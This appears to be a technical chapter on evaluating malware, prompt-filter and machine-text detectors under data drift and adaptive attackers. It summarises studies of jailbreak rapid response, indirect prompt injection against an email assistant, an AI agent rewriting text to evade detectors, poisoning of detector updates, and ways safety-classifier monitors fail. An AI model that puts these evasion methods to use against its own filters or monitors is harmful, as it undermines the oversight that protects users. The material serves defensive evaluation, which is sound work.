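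Performance should be plotted against k, the number of examples used from the new data, from zero up to the within-target control. The company can then see where the curve levels off and decide how many labels to buy. The probes fitted on pairs had an AUROC of 0.888 with two pairs, 0.939 with ten and 0.947 with twenty, so most of the benefit came from the first ten. In Han's experiments on MVTec AD 2, the mean gain was 4.2 points with two images, 9.5 with four and 18.3 with eight, and was still growing at the largest k.

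The curve also needs a baseline that uses unlabelled target data, because labelled examples are worth collecting only if they improve on it. *CyberCane* fits two normal distributions to the scores of unlabelled emails, treats the lower one as legitimate mail, and sets the threshold from it. On the emails from 2025, this left the trained detectors with FPRs between 5% and 10%, against a budget of 1%. On shifts between older collections, it brought the best trained detector's FPR to between 0.2% and 3.4%.

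Finally, the evaluator should test the recalibrated detector on the old data. In the earlier example where every score was 1 higher on the new source, raising the threshold by 1 brings the new source's FPR back to 5%. But if the company also uses the new threshold on the old source, the TPR there falls from 91% to 64%. It could avoid this with a separate threshold for each source, if the filter knows which source a text came from.

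Recalibration can also do harm when the data has not shifted. On two benchmarks without deliberate changes in lighting or viewpoint, Han's method changed the AUROC of the seven detectors by between −1.9 and +1.8 points. But when PatchCore used features from CLIP, recalibration lowered its AUROC by 16.3 points on one of the benchmarks. For a prompt filter, the retest should include harmless prompts in the same format as the added attacks. Akhi's main test had no harmless encoded prompts, so its accuracy of 96.5% did not reflect that the classifier would block nine out of ten of them.

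## Updating a detector as data and attacks change over time

A company that recalibrates its filter in January will have to do it again, because customers keep asking new things and attackers keep trying new wordings. To find out whether a filter can keep up, an evaluator replays the past in order:

1. Train the detector on data up to some date.
2. Test it, unchanged, on the next period, such as a month.
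3. Label at most B examples from that month and update the detector with them.
4. Go on to the following month and repeat from step 2.

The test has to come before the update, or the detector will already have been trained on some of the test labels. When the label budget B is 0, the replay measures how a frozen detector's performance changes over time.

### Random splits and knowledge of the future

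The order makes a large difference. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed this by retesting two published classifiers on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. Drebin is a linear classifier that uses features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid is a random forest that uses patterns in an app's function calls. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine precision and TPR.

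| Training and test data | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random folds from all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training apps newer than the test apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Benign and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Malware comes in families of close variants. Random folds put at least one member of almost every family into the training data, including families that were still unknown when test apps from other families appeared. In the third row, a classifier can score well by recognizing which period an app comes from, for instance by spotting Android functions that didn't exist when the malware was written. The company would create the same problem by training on this year's attacks and five-year-old benign emails.

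Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for evaluating malware detectors. Every training example must be older than every test example, each month's test set must draw both its benign and malicious examples from that month, and the share of malware in the test must match real use. The last rule matters because F1 depends on prevalence. MaMaDroid had a reported F1 of up to 0.99 on data with 86% malware. With 90% malware in both training and test data, it still reached 0.96 in the correct time order, but a classifier that flags everything has an F1 of 0.95 at that prevalence.

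To compare detectors over a whole replay, Pendlebury and colleagues use the area under time. If f(k) is a measure such as F1 in month k, then over N months

AUT(f, N) = (1/(N − 1)) · Σₖ₌₁ᴺ⁻¹ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2

If a detector's monthly F1 scores are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, the normalized area under the F1 curve is (0.80 + 0.65 + 0.50)/3 = 0.65. A detector that stays at 0.65 has the same area, as does one that climbs from 0.4 to 0.9 through the same values, so the monthly curve has to be reported too. Over 24 months, a deep neural network had an area of 0.64, Drebin 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32. The neural network and Drebin had scored about the same on random folds, and Drebin was better for the first few months, so a company that retrains every quarter might reasonably prefer Drebin.

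A fall in F1 can also come from a poor operating point. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised the share of malware in MaMaDroid's training data from 10% to 50%, the area under its F1 curve over time rose from 0.32 to 0.53 without any new labels. Missed malware fell from 5,689 apps to 2,689, while false alarms rose from 274 to 4,160. Some of MaMaDroid's apparent ageing probably came from an operating point that flagged too few apps.

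### What a label budget buys

Pendlebury and colleagues then updated the classifiers every month using uncertainty sampling. They labelled the apps whose classification was most uncertain and added them to the training data.

| Share of apps labelled | Labels over two years | AUT of Drebin | AUT of MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.577 | 0.317 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.708 | 0.456 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.782 | 0.615 |
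| 10% | 7,189 | 0.796 | 0.656 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.821 | 0.674 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.818 | 0.679 |

The first 709 labels, about 30 a month, gave Drebin more than half of the possible improvement. That is far fewer than the 80 files a day that an average company can label by hand, according to an earlier estimate that Pendlebury and colleagues cite. But the percentages don't carry over to real traffic. VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, receives more than a million new files a day, and 1% of those would be 10,000.

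The classifier can also leave uncertain apps for an analyst to check. This raised Drebin's area to 0.717, about as much as the 709 labels did, but left 10,283 apps to check. It lowered MaMaDroid's area to 0.280. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), adds that even regularly retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

### When the ranking depends on the measure

Average F1 over time is a reasonable first measure, but an operator also needs to know how much performance varies from month to month and whether the detector's confidence helps predict its errors. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) added measures of both in *AURORA*. They gave each classifier a year of labelled Android apps, then 50, 100, 200 or 400 new labels a month.

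They measure stability by dividing the standard deviation of monthly F1 by its mean. The same standard deviation therefore counts as less stable when the mean is lower. For example, 0.05 is about 5% of a mean of 0.95 but 11% of a mean of 0.45.

To evaluate confidence, they sort the predictions from most to least confident and compute the error rate among the k most confident, for every k. The average of these error rates is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. Suppose there are four predictions and one is wrong. If the wrong one is the least confident, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.06. If it is the most confident, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.52. Accuracy is 75% in both cases, but the difference in ranking matters for uncertainty sampling, which selects the least confident predictions for labeling and so would select the error first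 in the first case and last in the second.

Finally, they simulate an operator who sends a fixed number of uncertain apps a month to an analyst, using a threshold based on earlier months. They measure F1 on the remaining apps and how far the number sent differs from the target, averaged over targets from 100 to 1,500 apps. The table shows some of the results on the hardest of their three datasets, with 50 new labels a month. The AURC figures are relative to the worst result on that dataset, which is set to 100.

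| Classifier | Mean F1 | Relative variation in F1 | AURC | F1 after rejection | Deviation from rejection target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCC | 75% | 25% | 23 | 70% | 57% |
| DeepDrebin, small starting set | 69% | 34% | 27 | 80% | 60% |
| CADE | 66% | 32% | 60 | 78% | 46% |
| Drebin, small starting set | 69% | 30% | 18 | 45% | 45% |
| Drebin, full starting set | 63% | 35% | 26 | 57% | 43% |

HCC and CADE are designed for data that drift, while DeepDrebin is a plain neural network on Drebin's features. HCC has the highest and most stable F1, but DeepDrebin overtakes it when an analyst handles the uncertain apps. Drebin stays closest to the planned workload. With 400 labels a month, DeepDrebin and HCC both have an F1 of 84%, but HCC's labels take more work because it needs each app's malware family as well as a verdict.

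Drebin with the small starting set has the best AURC in the table, but its F1 drops from 69% to 45% when it rejects uncertain apps. Herzog and colleagues point out that AURC counts every error the same, regardless of class. Most apps are benign, so a classifier can have few errors among its confident predictions just by being confident about benign apps. If it is uncertain about most of the malware it catches, rejection discards those correct detections.

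More labels didn't always improve results. On another dataset, HCC's F1 fell from 91% to 86% when the budget went from 200 labels a month to 400, and its relative variation rose from 4% to 27%. Keeping less old data sometimes helped. On the hardest dataset, with 100 labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 was 57% with all of the first year's data and 75% with only 4,800 apps from that year. Herzog and colleagues suggest that the old data outweigh the new. In one of their datasets, 50 new labels amount to 0.1% of the first year's data, and four years of them to about 4%.

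### Keeping up with drift while under attack

All these replays use malware as its authors released it. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) asked whether a detector that keeps up with drift can also withstand an attacker who alters malware to evade it. Their detector, AdvDA, learns from older Windows malware and 500 labelled files from the current month, and is trained to represent both in the same way. They tested it on the following month, for five months in a row. Between 35% and 50% of the malware families in those months were absent from the month before.

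Li and colleagues used two attackers and also trained defended versions of the model on altered files. The white-box attacker changes the model's numeric inputs without having to produce a working program. The black-box attacker sees only the model's scores and has to keep the program working. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and the true positive rate on unaltered malware, averaged over months and over false positive rate budgets of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

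| Altered files in training | Small white-box changes | Larger white-box changes | Black-box attack | TPR without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Small white-box changes | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Larger white-box changes | 1.2% | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| Black-box, current month only | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Black-box, older files too | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

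Monthly updates gave no protection against the white-box attacker. Training against one attacker did little or nothing to protect against the other, and training on small changes left the detector exposed to larger ones.

The version in the last row has the lowest black-box success rate, but it is the worst choice against that attacker because it catches less than a third of malware even without an attack. The success rate counts only malware the detector would otherwise have caught. If the rates applied to all detected malware, the undefended detector would still catch about 61% of malware under the black-box attack, the version trained on the current month 66%, and the version in the last row only 30%.

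These figures are rough because Li and colleagues attacked only the files that all nine versions of the detector caught. This makes the comparison fair but leaves out the borderline malware that is probably easiest to hide. Their benign files had no dates, so they had to assume that benign software didn't change, and the study can't show whether the thresholds would have stayed within their FPR budgets over time.

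### Updating after the first few attacks

Monthly updates are slow if a new jailbreak spreads within hours. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing very few examples. They used six attack strategies against three language models, each behind a filter that checks the user's input. After the defender had seen one or more successful attacks from each strategy, another language model wrote similar ones, up to 1,000 per strategy. The defender then used these and a set of benign prompts in one of five ways:

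- fine-tune the filter
- train a logistic regression on numerical representations of the prompts
- have a language model write text patterns to block
- show the filter the five most similar known attacks each time it checks a prompt
- add a protective instruction to the end of each user's prompt

With one example per strategy, both the fine-tuned filter and the text patterns cut the success rate of new attacks from the same strategies more than 15-fold. The fine-tuned filter did best, with an average reduction of 99.6%. On unseen variants of the strategies, its reduction fell to 93.6%, so 6.4% of the originally successful attacks got through instead of 0.4%, which is sixteen times as many. The text patterns lost much more of their effect on these variants.

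Much of the improvement came from the generated examples. When the defender fine-tuned the filter only on copies of the observed attacks, the average success rate over familiar attacks and variants was 12%, compared with about 1.3% when the defender used the full set of generated examples.

All five methods made the system refuse more of the benign user prompts in WildChat. The increase was smallest for the fine-tuned filter, whose threshold Peng and colleagues had set to keep refusals at their old level. However, they had also trained the filter on WildChat prompts, which they acknowledge probably explains part of the good result. Ordinary chats are also an easy test. In Akhi's experiment, the harm from adding 24 attacks appeared only on harmless prompts in the same format as the attacks.

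Peng and colleagues say this would help in practice only if someone notices the new jailbreak quickly, the developer updates the filter quickly, and a single success is not enough to cause serious harm. The jailbreak variants they tested were fixed in advance, so nobody tried to get past the updated filter. They note that attackers who knew the response method might find ways to exploit it.

### Several rounds, without labels

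Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, have since tested a detector against an attacker over several rounds, using machine-written text instead of jailbreaks. In each round, an AI agent revised its instructions for rewriting text until the current detector accepted the result as human. The researchers then retrained the detector on all the machine-written text from earlier rounds and let the agent try again. A conventional detector, retrained with labels each time, caught only 49.2% of the newest machine-written sentences in the third round. The attacker needed more attempts as the rounds went on, but it could always adapt to the latest version of the detector.

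Ren and colleagues' alternative is to let the detector move last, by adapting it to the texts it is about to judge. This is called test-time adaptation. The detector has a set U of unlabelled texts and a set H of texts known to be human, and looks for a classifier f that solves

minimise P_U(f(X) = human), subject to P_H(f(X) = human) = 1

The detector f must accept all the known human texts in H and as few of the unlabelled texts in U as possible. The human texts in U resemble those in H, so f accepts them as well. It rejects texts that don't resemble H, including rewritten text of a kind that was never labelled in its training data.

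With this method, the detector caught 99% of machine-written sentences in the third round. Its balanced accuracy was 94.4%, which implies an FPR of about 10%. The conventional detector had about the same FPR, so the gain in TPR didn't come from flagging more human text. Pangram, a commercial detector, is harder to compare because its balanced accuracy implies almost no false positives. Its TPR fell from 96% on simple machine-written text to 27% on the rewritten kind. However, a university that accuses students based on a flag couldn't use a detector that flags one human sentence in ten.

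The method depends on H still being representative, but human writing changes too. Ren and colleagues trained a conventional detector on scientific abstracts from 2010 and tested it on later ones, all from before language models were in wide use. Its FPR on human sentences rose from 14% in 2010 to 27% in 2020. When they instead adapted a detector using known machine-written text in place of H, along with unlabelled text from the test year, its FPR stayed near 10%. This works if the machine-written examples are up to date. If both kinds of writing change and the defender has no recent, verified examples of either, the classifier has no reliable reference data.

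This method would be harder to use for a prompt filter. If 1% of prompts are attacks, a batch of 1,000 contains about ten, perhaps of several different kinds. By contrast, thousands of people use the same few language models and rewriting tools, so the text they produce has much in common.

### Noticing that an update is due

Even a company that can't update without labels might use unlabelled traffic to decide when to buy some. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, monitored the scores of four safety classifiers. The monitor compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with an equally large benign sample from the start, using the largest gap between their cumulative distributions:

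D = maxₛ |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|

An alarm sounds when D exceeds a level that benign streams rarely reach. In 800 runs, each with 500 benign prompts followed by 300 from a shifted set, the alarm always sounded eventually. In 86.8% of runs, it sounded only after the shift and stayed silent on a separate benign stream. With a window of 100, detection took about 40 prompts on average.

But the shifted prompts were mostly harmful, so traffic went from no attacks to almost all attacks. If a share ε of recent prompts are attacks and the rest are unchanged, the true gap between the score distributions is at most ε. Two samples of 100 scores from the same distribution typically differ by about 0.12 by chance, so an attack rate of 1% would be too small to detect. In one of Leong's simulations, attacks had to reach 20% of traffic before the monitor detected them at least 80% of the time. A method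 that accumulates small deviations could detect an attack rate of 4%, after about 930 prompts.

Harmless variety also triggered the monitor, whose false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on a mix of benign traffic from five kinds of source. In 38 of 40 runs, it missed attacks built to fool the classifier it monitored, because a successful evasion gets a benign score. However, each run had only 22 such attacks, so the alarm would have been hard to trigger anyway.

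Leong's second step, after an alarm, is conformal adaptation. The classifier returns a set of labels instead of one. It includes a label y if 1 − p_y(x), where p_y(x) is the probability it gives that label, is below a cut-off chosen so that the set contains the true label for 90% of calibration examples. A set with both labels, or neither, counts as an abstention. When the data shift, each calibration example gets a weight

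w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

so that examples resembling the new traffic count for more in choosing the cut-off. A second classifier, trained to tell old inputs from new ones, estimates this ratio.

For three of the four safety classifiers, the second classifier separated old from new examples perfectly, because it had hundreds or thousands of features and only a few hundred examples. Every calibration example therefore got the minimum weight, and equal weights are almost the same as no weights. On paraphrased harmful prompts, the share of Llama Guard's prediction sets that contained the true label fell from 0.89 to about 0.18, and the adaptation raised it only to 0.19. The failure produced no error message, and the usual diagnostic, the effective sample size, was at its maximum of 300, which would normally be a good sign.

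Compressing the features to 32 dimensions raised the share of Llama Guard's prediction sets that contained the true label from 0.555 to 0.885 on a collection of real jailbreaks. However, a set with both labels always contains the true one, and Leong didn't measure how often the classifier abstained by giving both, so the improvement could mean much more work for human reviewers. The weights also correct only for covariate shift, but the labels shifted here too, since the calibration examples were all benign and the new ones all harmful.

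### How updates go wrong

The simplest risk is delay. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts a day and the current filter lets through 90. An update that arrives after two days and lets through 20 a day allows 1,340 successes over 60 days. An update that lets through only 5 a day but takes 30 days to arrive allows 2,850. Comparing the filters only after their updates would favour the slower one. Delays of this length occur. When GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, Ren and colleagues found that Pangram recognised only 34% of the model's abstracts as even partly machine-written, and detection improved markedly with a new version in May. Pangram had reported a TPR of 99.5% on the model's text, and the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

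Replaying historical data to evaluate a detector can hide the delay in getting reliable labels. Pendlebury and colleagues stopped their data at the end of 2016 because antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. That makes their labels reliable, but an analyst retraining a classifier in early 2015 wouldn't have had all of them yet. The replay keeps the apps in chronological order but uses some of the labels too early. A stricter replay would release each label only once it became available.

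Updating a detector can also make it lose what it learned earlier. Han, Wang and colleagues studied this problem in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, using detectors that learn only from normal behaviour, such as ordinary network traffic, and flag whatever departs from it. When normal behaviour changes, these detectors need new examples, but training on those alone can make them flag old behaviour that is still normal. To reduce this, Han, Wang and colleagues estimate how much each model parameter matters for recognising the old behaviour and penalise changes to the important ones.

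Testing only on the next month doesn't reveal forgetting unless old attacks return that month. DeepDrebin did better without most of its first year of data, which suggests that the old malware had become less useful for recognising the new. But an attacker who learns that a filter no longer catches last year's attacks can reuse them with no extra effort. The evaluator should therefore retest the detector on every earlier month after each update. If the company's filter caught 90% of March's attacks in April and catches 60% of them in September, forgetting has cut its detection rate on those attacks by a third.

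The third risk is that attackers supply some of the examples. Detectors that label their own training data can go wrong even without an attacker, since each version trains on the confident mistakes of the last. Herzog and colleagues left out one such system, DroidEvolver, because earlier work had found a high risk of this self-poisoning. An attacker could also cause such mistakes on purpose. If the company labels 50 emails a month, chosen by uncertainty sampling, an attacker could use up all 50 labels by sending a few hundred ambiguous but harmless emails. With test-time adaptation, an attacker who gets machine-written text into the set of known human texts makes the classifier accept similar text.

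Rapid response can also make a filter block harmless inputs. If an attacker puts a jailbreak inside a copy of a company's invoice template, the language model that generates similar attacks may reproduce the template too, and the updated filter may start blocking invoices.

None of the experiments in this section included an attacker who tried to corrupt the update, so the size of this risk is unknown. An evaluator could measure it by replaying the same months of data twice, once with clean updates and once with a few attacker-chosen examples in each update, and comparing both error rates month by month.

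## Testing against an adversary who responds to the detector

Most of the tests so far used attacks prepared without regard to the detector. But if the company's filter blocks an attacker's prompt, the attacker can reword it and try again, so the company also needs to know how many malicious requests have at least one wording that the filter lets through.

### The worst case for each input

Take n malicious inputs x₁ to xₙ and a set A of allowed attacks, where a(x) is the version of x that attack a produces. Let D(x) be 1 if the detector flags x and 0 if it doesn't. Then

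average detection rate = (1/n) · Σᵢ (1/|A|) · Σₐ D(a(xᵢ))

worst-case detection rate = (1/n) · Σᵢ minₐ D(a(xᵢ))

The minimum for an input is 1 only if the detector flags every version of it. A version that gets past the detector but no longer works on the assistant is useless to the attacker, so the evaluator counts it as flagged.

Suppose the company tries three attacks on the same 100 malicious prompts, and the filter catches 90, 85 and 80 of them. The average is 85%. The worst case depends on how far the 10, 15 and 20 missed prompts overlap:

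| Overlap between the missed prompts | Prompts that some attack gets through | Worst-case detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete (the 10 are among the 15, and the 15 among the 20) | 20 | 80% |
| What chance would produce | about 39 | about 61% |
| None | 45 | 55% |

The same three detection rates could produce any of the three rows, so the evaluator has to record which prompts got past the detector under each attack. The 80% figure is right for an attacker who must use one method for every prompt, but too high for one who can choose a method for each prompt, unless the overlap is complete.

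In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues recommend the per-input worst-case figure, partly because it allows defences to be compared when, as is common, each does better against a different attack. They add that the strongest single attack often comes close to this worst case. Their experience is with images, whereas a prompt filter faces methods as different as encoding and persuasion, so the inputs it misses may overlap less from one method to another.

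The FPR has to appear next to the worst-case rate, because a filter that flags everything has a worst-case detection rate of 100%.

### A weak attack looks like a strong detector

No evaluator can try every allowed attack, so the lowest detection rate measured is only an upper bound on the true worst case, apart from sampling error. Trying more attacks may lower this figure but can't raise it. A mathematical proof would give a lower bound, but Carlini and colleagues point out that such proofs usually cover only a specific set of examples. When an attack finds no way to evade the detector, the detection rate doesn't show whether none existed or the search missed it.

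Adapting an attack to the defence doesn't guarantee that it is strong. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compared adaptive and non-adaptive versions of three attacks against eight defences. The adaptive version did at least as well in 16 of the 24 cases and worse in the other eight. The suspected reason is that some defences made the attack's search noisy without removing the inputs that would succeed. The minimum should therefore include non-adaptive attacks.

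### Lessons from image classifiers

Most of what researchers know about testing detectors against adaptive adversaries comes from work on adversarial images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors of such images against three kinds of attacker: one who didn't know a detector existed, one who knew its training method, and one who knew everything about it.

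One of the detectors was a classifier of handwritten digits with an extra class for altered images. It recognised 98.5% of the images that an attacker had altered to fool the original classifier. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack on the classifier with the extra class, it succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10% larger. Another detector was a separate network, and they merged it with the classifier into a single function with eleven outputs and attacked that. They warn that the most obvious choice of function often makes a detector look much more robust than it is.

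A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from one conference that were claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge. Attacks on images usually follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. Seven of the nine defences worked by making the gradient useless, for instance through random resizing or a step that has no derivative. Images that fooled the classifier still existed, and new attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The paper proposing the random-resizing defence had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible, but averaging the gradient over many random resizings was enough to reduce the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

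Another of the seven was a detector based on the distances between an image and its neighbours. Its makers had tested it with an attack designed to fool the classifier and lower the detector's score at once, but this attack never succeeded. A simpler attack in *Obfuscated Gradients* ignored the detector and made the classifier very confident of a wrong answer. The detector accepted 97% of the resulting images, compared with 98% of unaltered ones.

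By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen of these defences and got past all of them using only known techniques. The original evaluators had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

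Many had also set the attack to optimise the wrong quantity. Suppose the company's filter scores each paragraph of an email and blocks the email if any paragraph scores above 0.5. An attack that minimises the average score could bring it down from 0.6 to 0.2 and still leave one paragraph at 0.9. The attack would fail even with a perfect search, and the evaluator might mistake that failure for evidence that the filter is robust.

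Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. That is probably less true now, since the AI agent in Ren and colleagues' experiment worked out new rewriting instructions for each version of a text detector. Adaptive attacks still break published defences, though. The attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) bypassed twelve defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time, although attack success rates were near zero in most of the original evaluations.

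### Planting a weakness to test the attack

An evaluator can check an attack by running it on a detector that is known to have a weakness. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, built such a check for image classifiers, called the binarization test. Suppose the attacker may change an image x by at most a distance ε. The test then works as follows:

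1. Generate many slightly altered copies of x, well within the distance ε, and at least one copy at exactly that distance.
2. Run all the copies through the defended network, up to its last layer.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one, trained to put x and the nearby copies in class 0 and the copies at distance ε in class 1. It has to classify all of them correctly.
4. Run the original attack on this modified network, starting from x. At least one allowed image in class 1 exists, so a good attack should find one.
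5. Repeat this for many images. The share of successes is the attack's score, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95.
6. Give a random search about the same number of tries. If it does nearly as well as the attack, the test was too easy to be informative.

The modified network keeps almost all of the original, including anything that might hinder an attack. The evaluator can make the test harder by adding more nearby copies, or easier by adding more copies at distance ε. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest starting with the hardest version and relaxing it until the attack gets a nearly perfect score; an attack that never does has failed the test.

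A defence with a detector needs two versions of the test. The regular version plants images that the detector accepts. But if the detector accepts almost everything near x, an attack that ignores the detector would pass. The inverted version therefore plants images that the detector flags, and the attack must find one of them. Only an attack that takes the detector into account should pass both versions.

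Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, each of which was broken either by a later attack or by their own. Eleven evaluations failed. In one case, the attack found a planted image only 4% of the time because the evaluation code had left part of the network in training mode, which changed the network's behaviour during the attack. After they corrected this and let the attack run longer, it found the image every time, and the defence's accuracy under attack dropped from the reported 60.15% to about 1%. In another case, the original attack had ignored the detector. A new attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector reduced the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

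A credible evaluation has to pass the test, but flawed ones can pass too. Two did, one because the test was too easy and the other because a sound attack had received the wrong labels. An evaluation that fails the test gives little reason to trust the defence, though the defence may still be strong.

The test doesn't apply directly to prompts, because there is no obvious way to measure the distance ε between texts. The company could still plant a weakness in a copy of its filter, for example by lowering the score of any prompt written as a recipe, and see whether the attack finds it. The score should fall gradually as a prompt becomes more like a recipe, because even good attacks would miss a weakness that depended on one secret word.

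### Detector-aware tests on images in 2026

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) is one of two recent studies that directly attack detectors of altered images. It leaves an image classifier unchanged and trains a second network, the verifier, on images altered to fool both. The detector flags an image if the verifier gives the classifier's answer a low probability. The study also attacks four simpler detectors, each through its own score. On three image datasets, between 97% and 100% of the images that fooled the classifier also got past these detectors.

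The simpler detectors' AUROC was often close to zero. On CIFAR-10, a detector that measures how far an image's internal features lie from the usual ones (the Mahalanobis distance) had an AUROC of 0.006, so the altered images looked more normal to it than almost all the real ones. A defender could flag images that look too normal, but an attacker who knew this would aim for a score in the middle of the range.

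The verifier did much better when the attack was under the same kind of limit as in training, which capped the change to each pixel. The table compares this with a limit on the total change to the image, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. Both columns give the TPR at an FPR of 5%.

| Dataset | Limit on each pixel | Limit on the total change |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38.8% | 2.7% |
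| SVHN | 41.7% | 2.4% |
| STL-10 | 46.9% | 62.0% |

In two of the three cases on the right, the verifier caught fewer attacks than flagging 5% of images at random would. Its AUROC in those two cases was still 0.65 and 0.72, so this is another example of a detector that is unusable at its operating point even though its ranking looks usable.

The figures on the left are also only upper bounds. Two other attacks with the same limit gave almost identical results, but all three use variants of the same gradient search, so their agreement adds little evidence. But training against the attacker clearly helped. Without it, the verifier's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.817 to 0.010.

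Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studies an unusual attack that alters an image until people can no longer recognise it, while the classifier keeps giving the correct label. A Mahalanobis detector flagged all of these images at an FPR of 5%. Borji then added the detector's distance to what the attack minimises:

classification error + λ · distance

The weight λ sets how hard the attack tries to avoid the detector.

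| λ | Images that keep their label | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 0% |
| 1 | 11% | 0% |

A very small weight was enough to evade the detector without reducing the attack's success. An evaluator who tried only λ = 1 would have seen the attack fail 89% of the time and might have concluded that evading the detector makes most attacks fail. The attack also evaded a second detector of the same type that Borji fitted on different images, so the attacker needs to know the detector's type but not its exact parameters.

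One variant, which models each class of image separately, flagged none of the adaptive images when its threshold was set on images not used to fit the detector. Its FPR was then about 4%. Borji had originally set the threshold on the same images used for fitting. With that threshold, the variant flagged every adaptive image at every value of λ, but its FPR on new, unaltered images was 77%. An adaptive test therefore needs the same careful calibration as any other, with the FPR measured on benign inputs not used to build the detector.

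### What a report has to state

A worst-case rate refers to a particular set of allowed attacks, and changing the set changes the rate. Carlini and colleagues ask every evaluation to specify the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, since otherwise no experiment could contradict its claim. For a deployed detector, the number of attempts and the defender's right to respond deserve separate entries:

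| What to state | Example for the company's filter |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | The attacker knows how the filter works and sees whether it blocks each prompt, but doesn't see the score |
| Goal | The assistant forwards a customer's emails to an outside address |
| Allowed changes | Any text of up to 500 words that still works on the assistant |
| Attempts | 100 prompts for each malicious request |
| Updates | The company leaves the filter unchanged during the test |

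Each entry can change the result. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier caught 39% of attacks under one set of allowed changes and 3% under another, with everything else the same. The second result wouldn't refute a claim of robustness only to attacks that stay within a limit on each pixel, but it would still matter to a user whose attackers don't respect that limit.

An attacker's knowledge includes the feedback it gets. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) notes that an attacker who sees only the assistant's ordinary answer may not be able to tell whether an injection worked. The study used another language model as the attacker, gave it ten attempts at each of 30 scenarios, and varied how much it knew. The defence held in 94% of cases against a static set of attacks and in 87% against the adaptive attacker. With 30 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs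 from about 70% to 95%, which is too wide to show how much adaptation helped.

Retrying can help even an attacker who learns nothing from failure. If each attempt at a request has an independent 2% chance of getting past the filter, the attacker succeeds within ten attempts 18% of the time and within a hundred attempts 87% of the time. If instead 2% of requests always get through and the rest never do, retrying doesn't help. Both filters catch 98% of single attempts, so the evaluator has to measure success per request at several numbers of attempts to tell them apart.

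In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) tested defences that rewrite a prompt or check the response. An attacker with ten attempts succeeded 8 to 40 percentage points more often than a fixed set of attack prompts did. On one of the two language models, testing with the fixed set also ranked two defences in the wrong order.

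### Who moves last

The last entry in the table, whether the defender may update, determines who gets to respond to whom. Suppose the company can choose between two filters and the attacker between two attacks, with these detection rates:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 95% | 40% |
| Filter B | 50% | 90% |

With the same filters and attacks, the share the company catches depends on who chooses first. If the company chooses first, the attacker will use attack 2 against filter A and attack 1 against filter B, so the company's best choice is B, which catches 50%. If the attacker chooses first, the company will answer attack 1 with filter A and attack 2 with filter B, so the attacker's best choice is attack 2, and the company catches 90%.

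Moving last never hurts. Let R(f, a) be the detection rate of filter f against attack a. For any f and a, the lowest rate of f over all attacks is at most R(f, a), which is at most the highest rate of any filter against a. It follows that

max_f min_a R(f, a) ≤ min_a max_f R(f, a)

The left side is the result when the attacker moves last, and the right side is the result when the defender moves last. A company that picks its filter based on results from a public set of attacks measures something close to the right side, but attackers can respond to the filter once it is in use.

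The company can do better by choosing a filter at random for each prompt. If it uses A 42% of the time, it catches about 69% of either attack, assuming the attacker knows the odds but not which filter is chosen. An attacker with several attempts can resend a prompt until it goes to the filter that is weaker against that attack.

Real defenders sometimes respond to attacks, for instance by updating after they observe one. An evaluator can include this by testing in rounds, but should report whether the attacker or the defender moved last. *Obfuscated Gradients* likens a final adaptive attack to a final evaluation on test data. If the company repairs its filter after that attack and reports the repaired filter's score on the same attack prompts, it has in effect trained on the test set.

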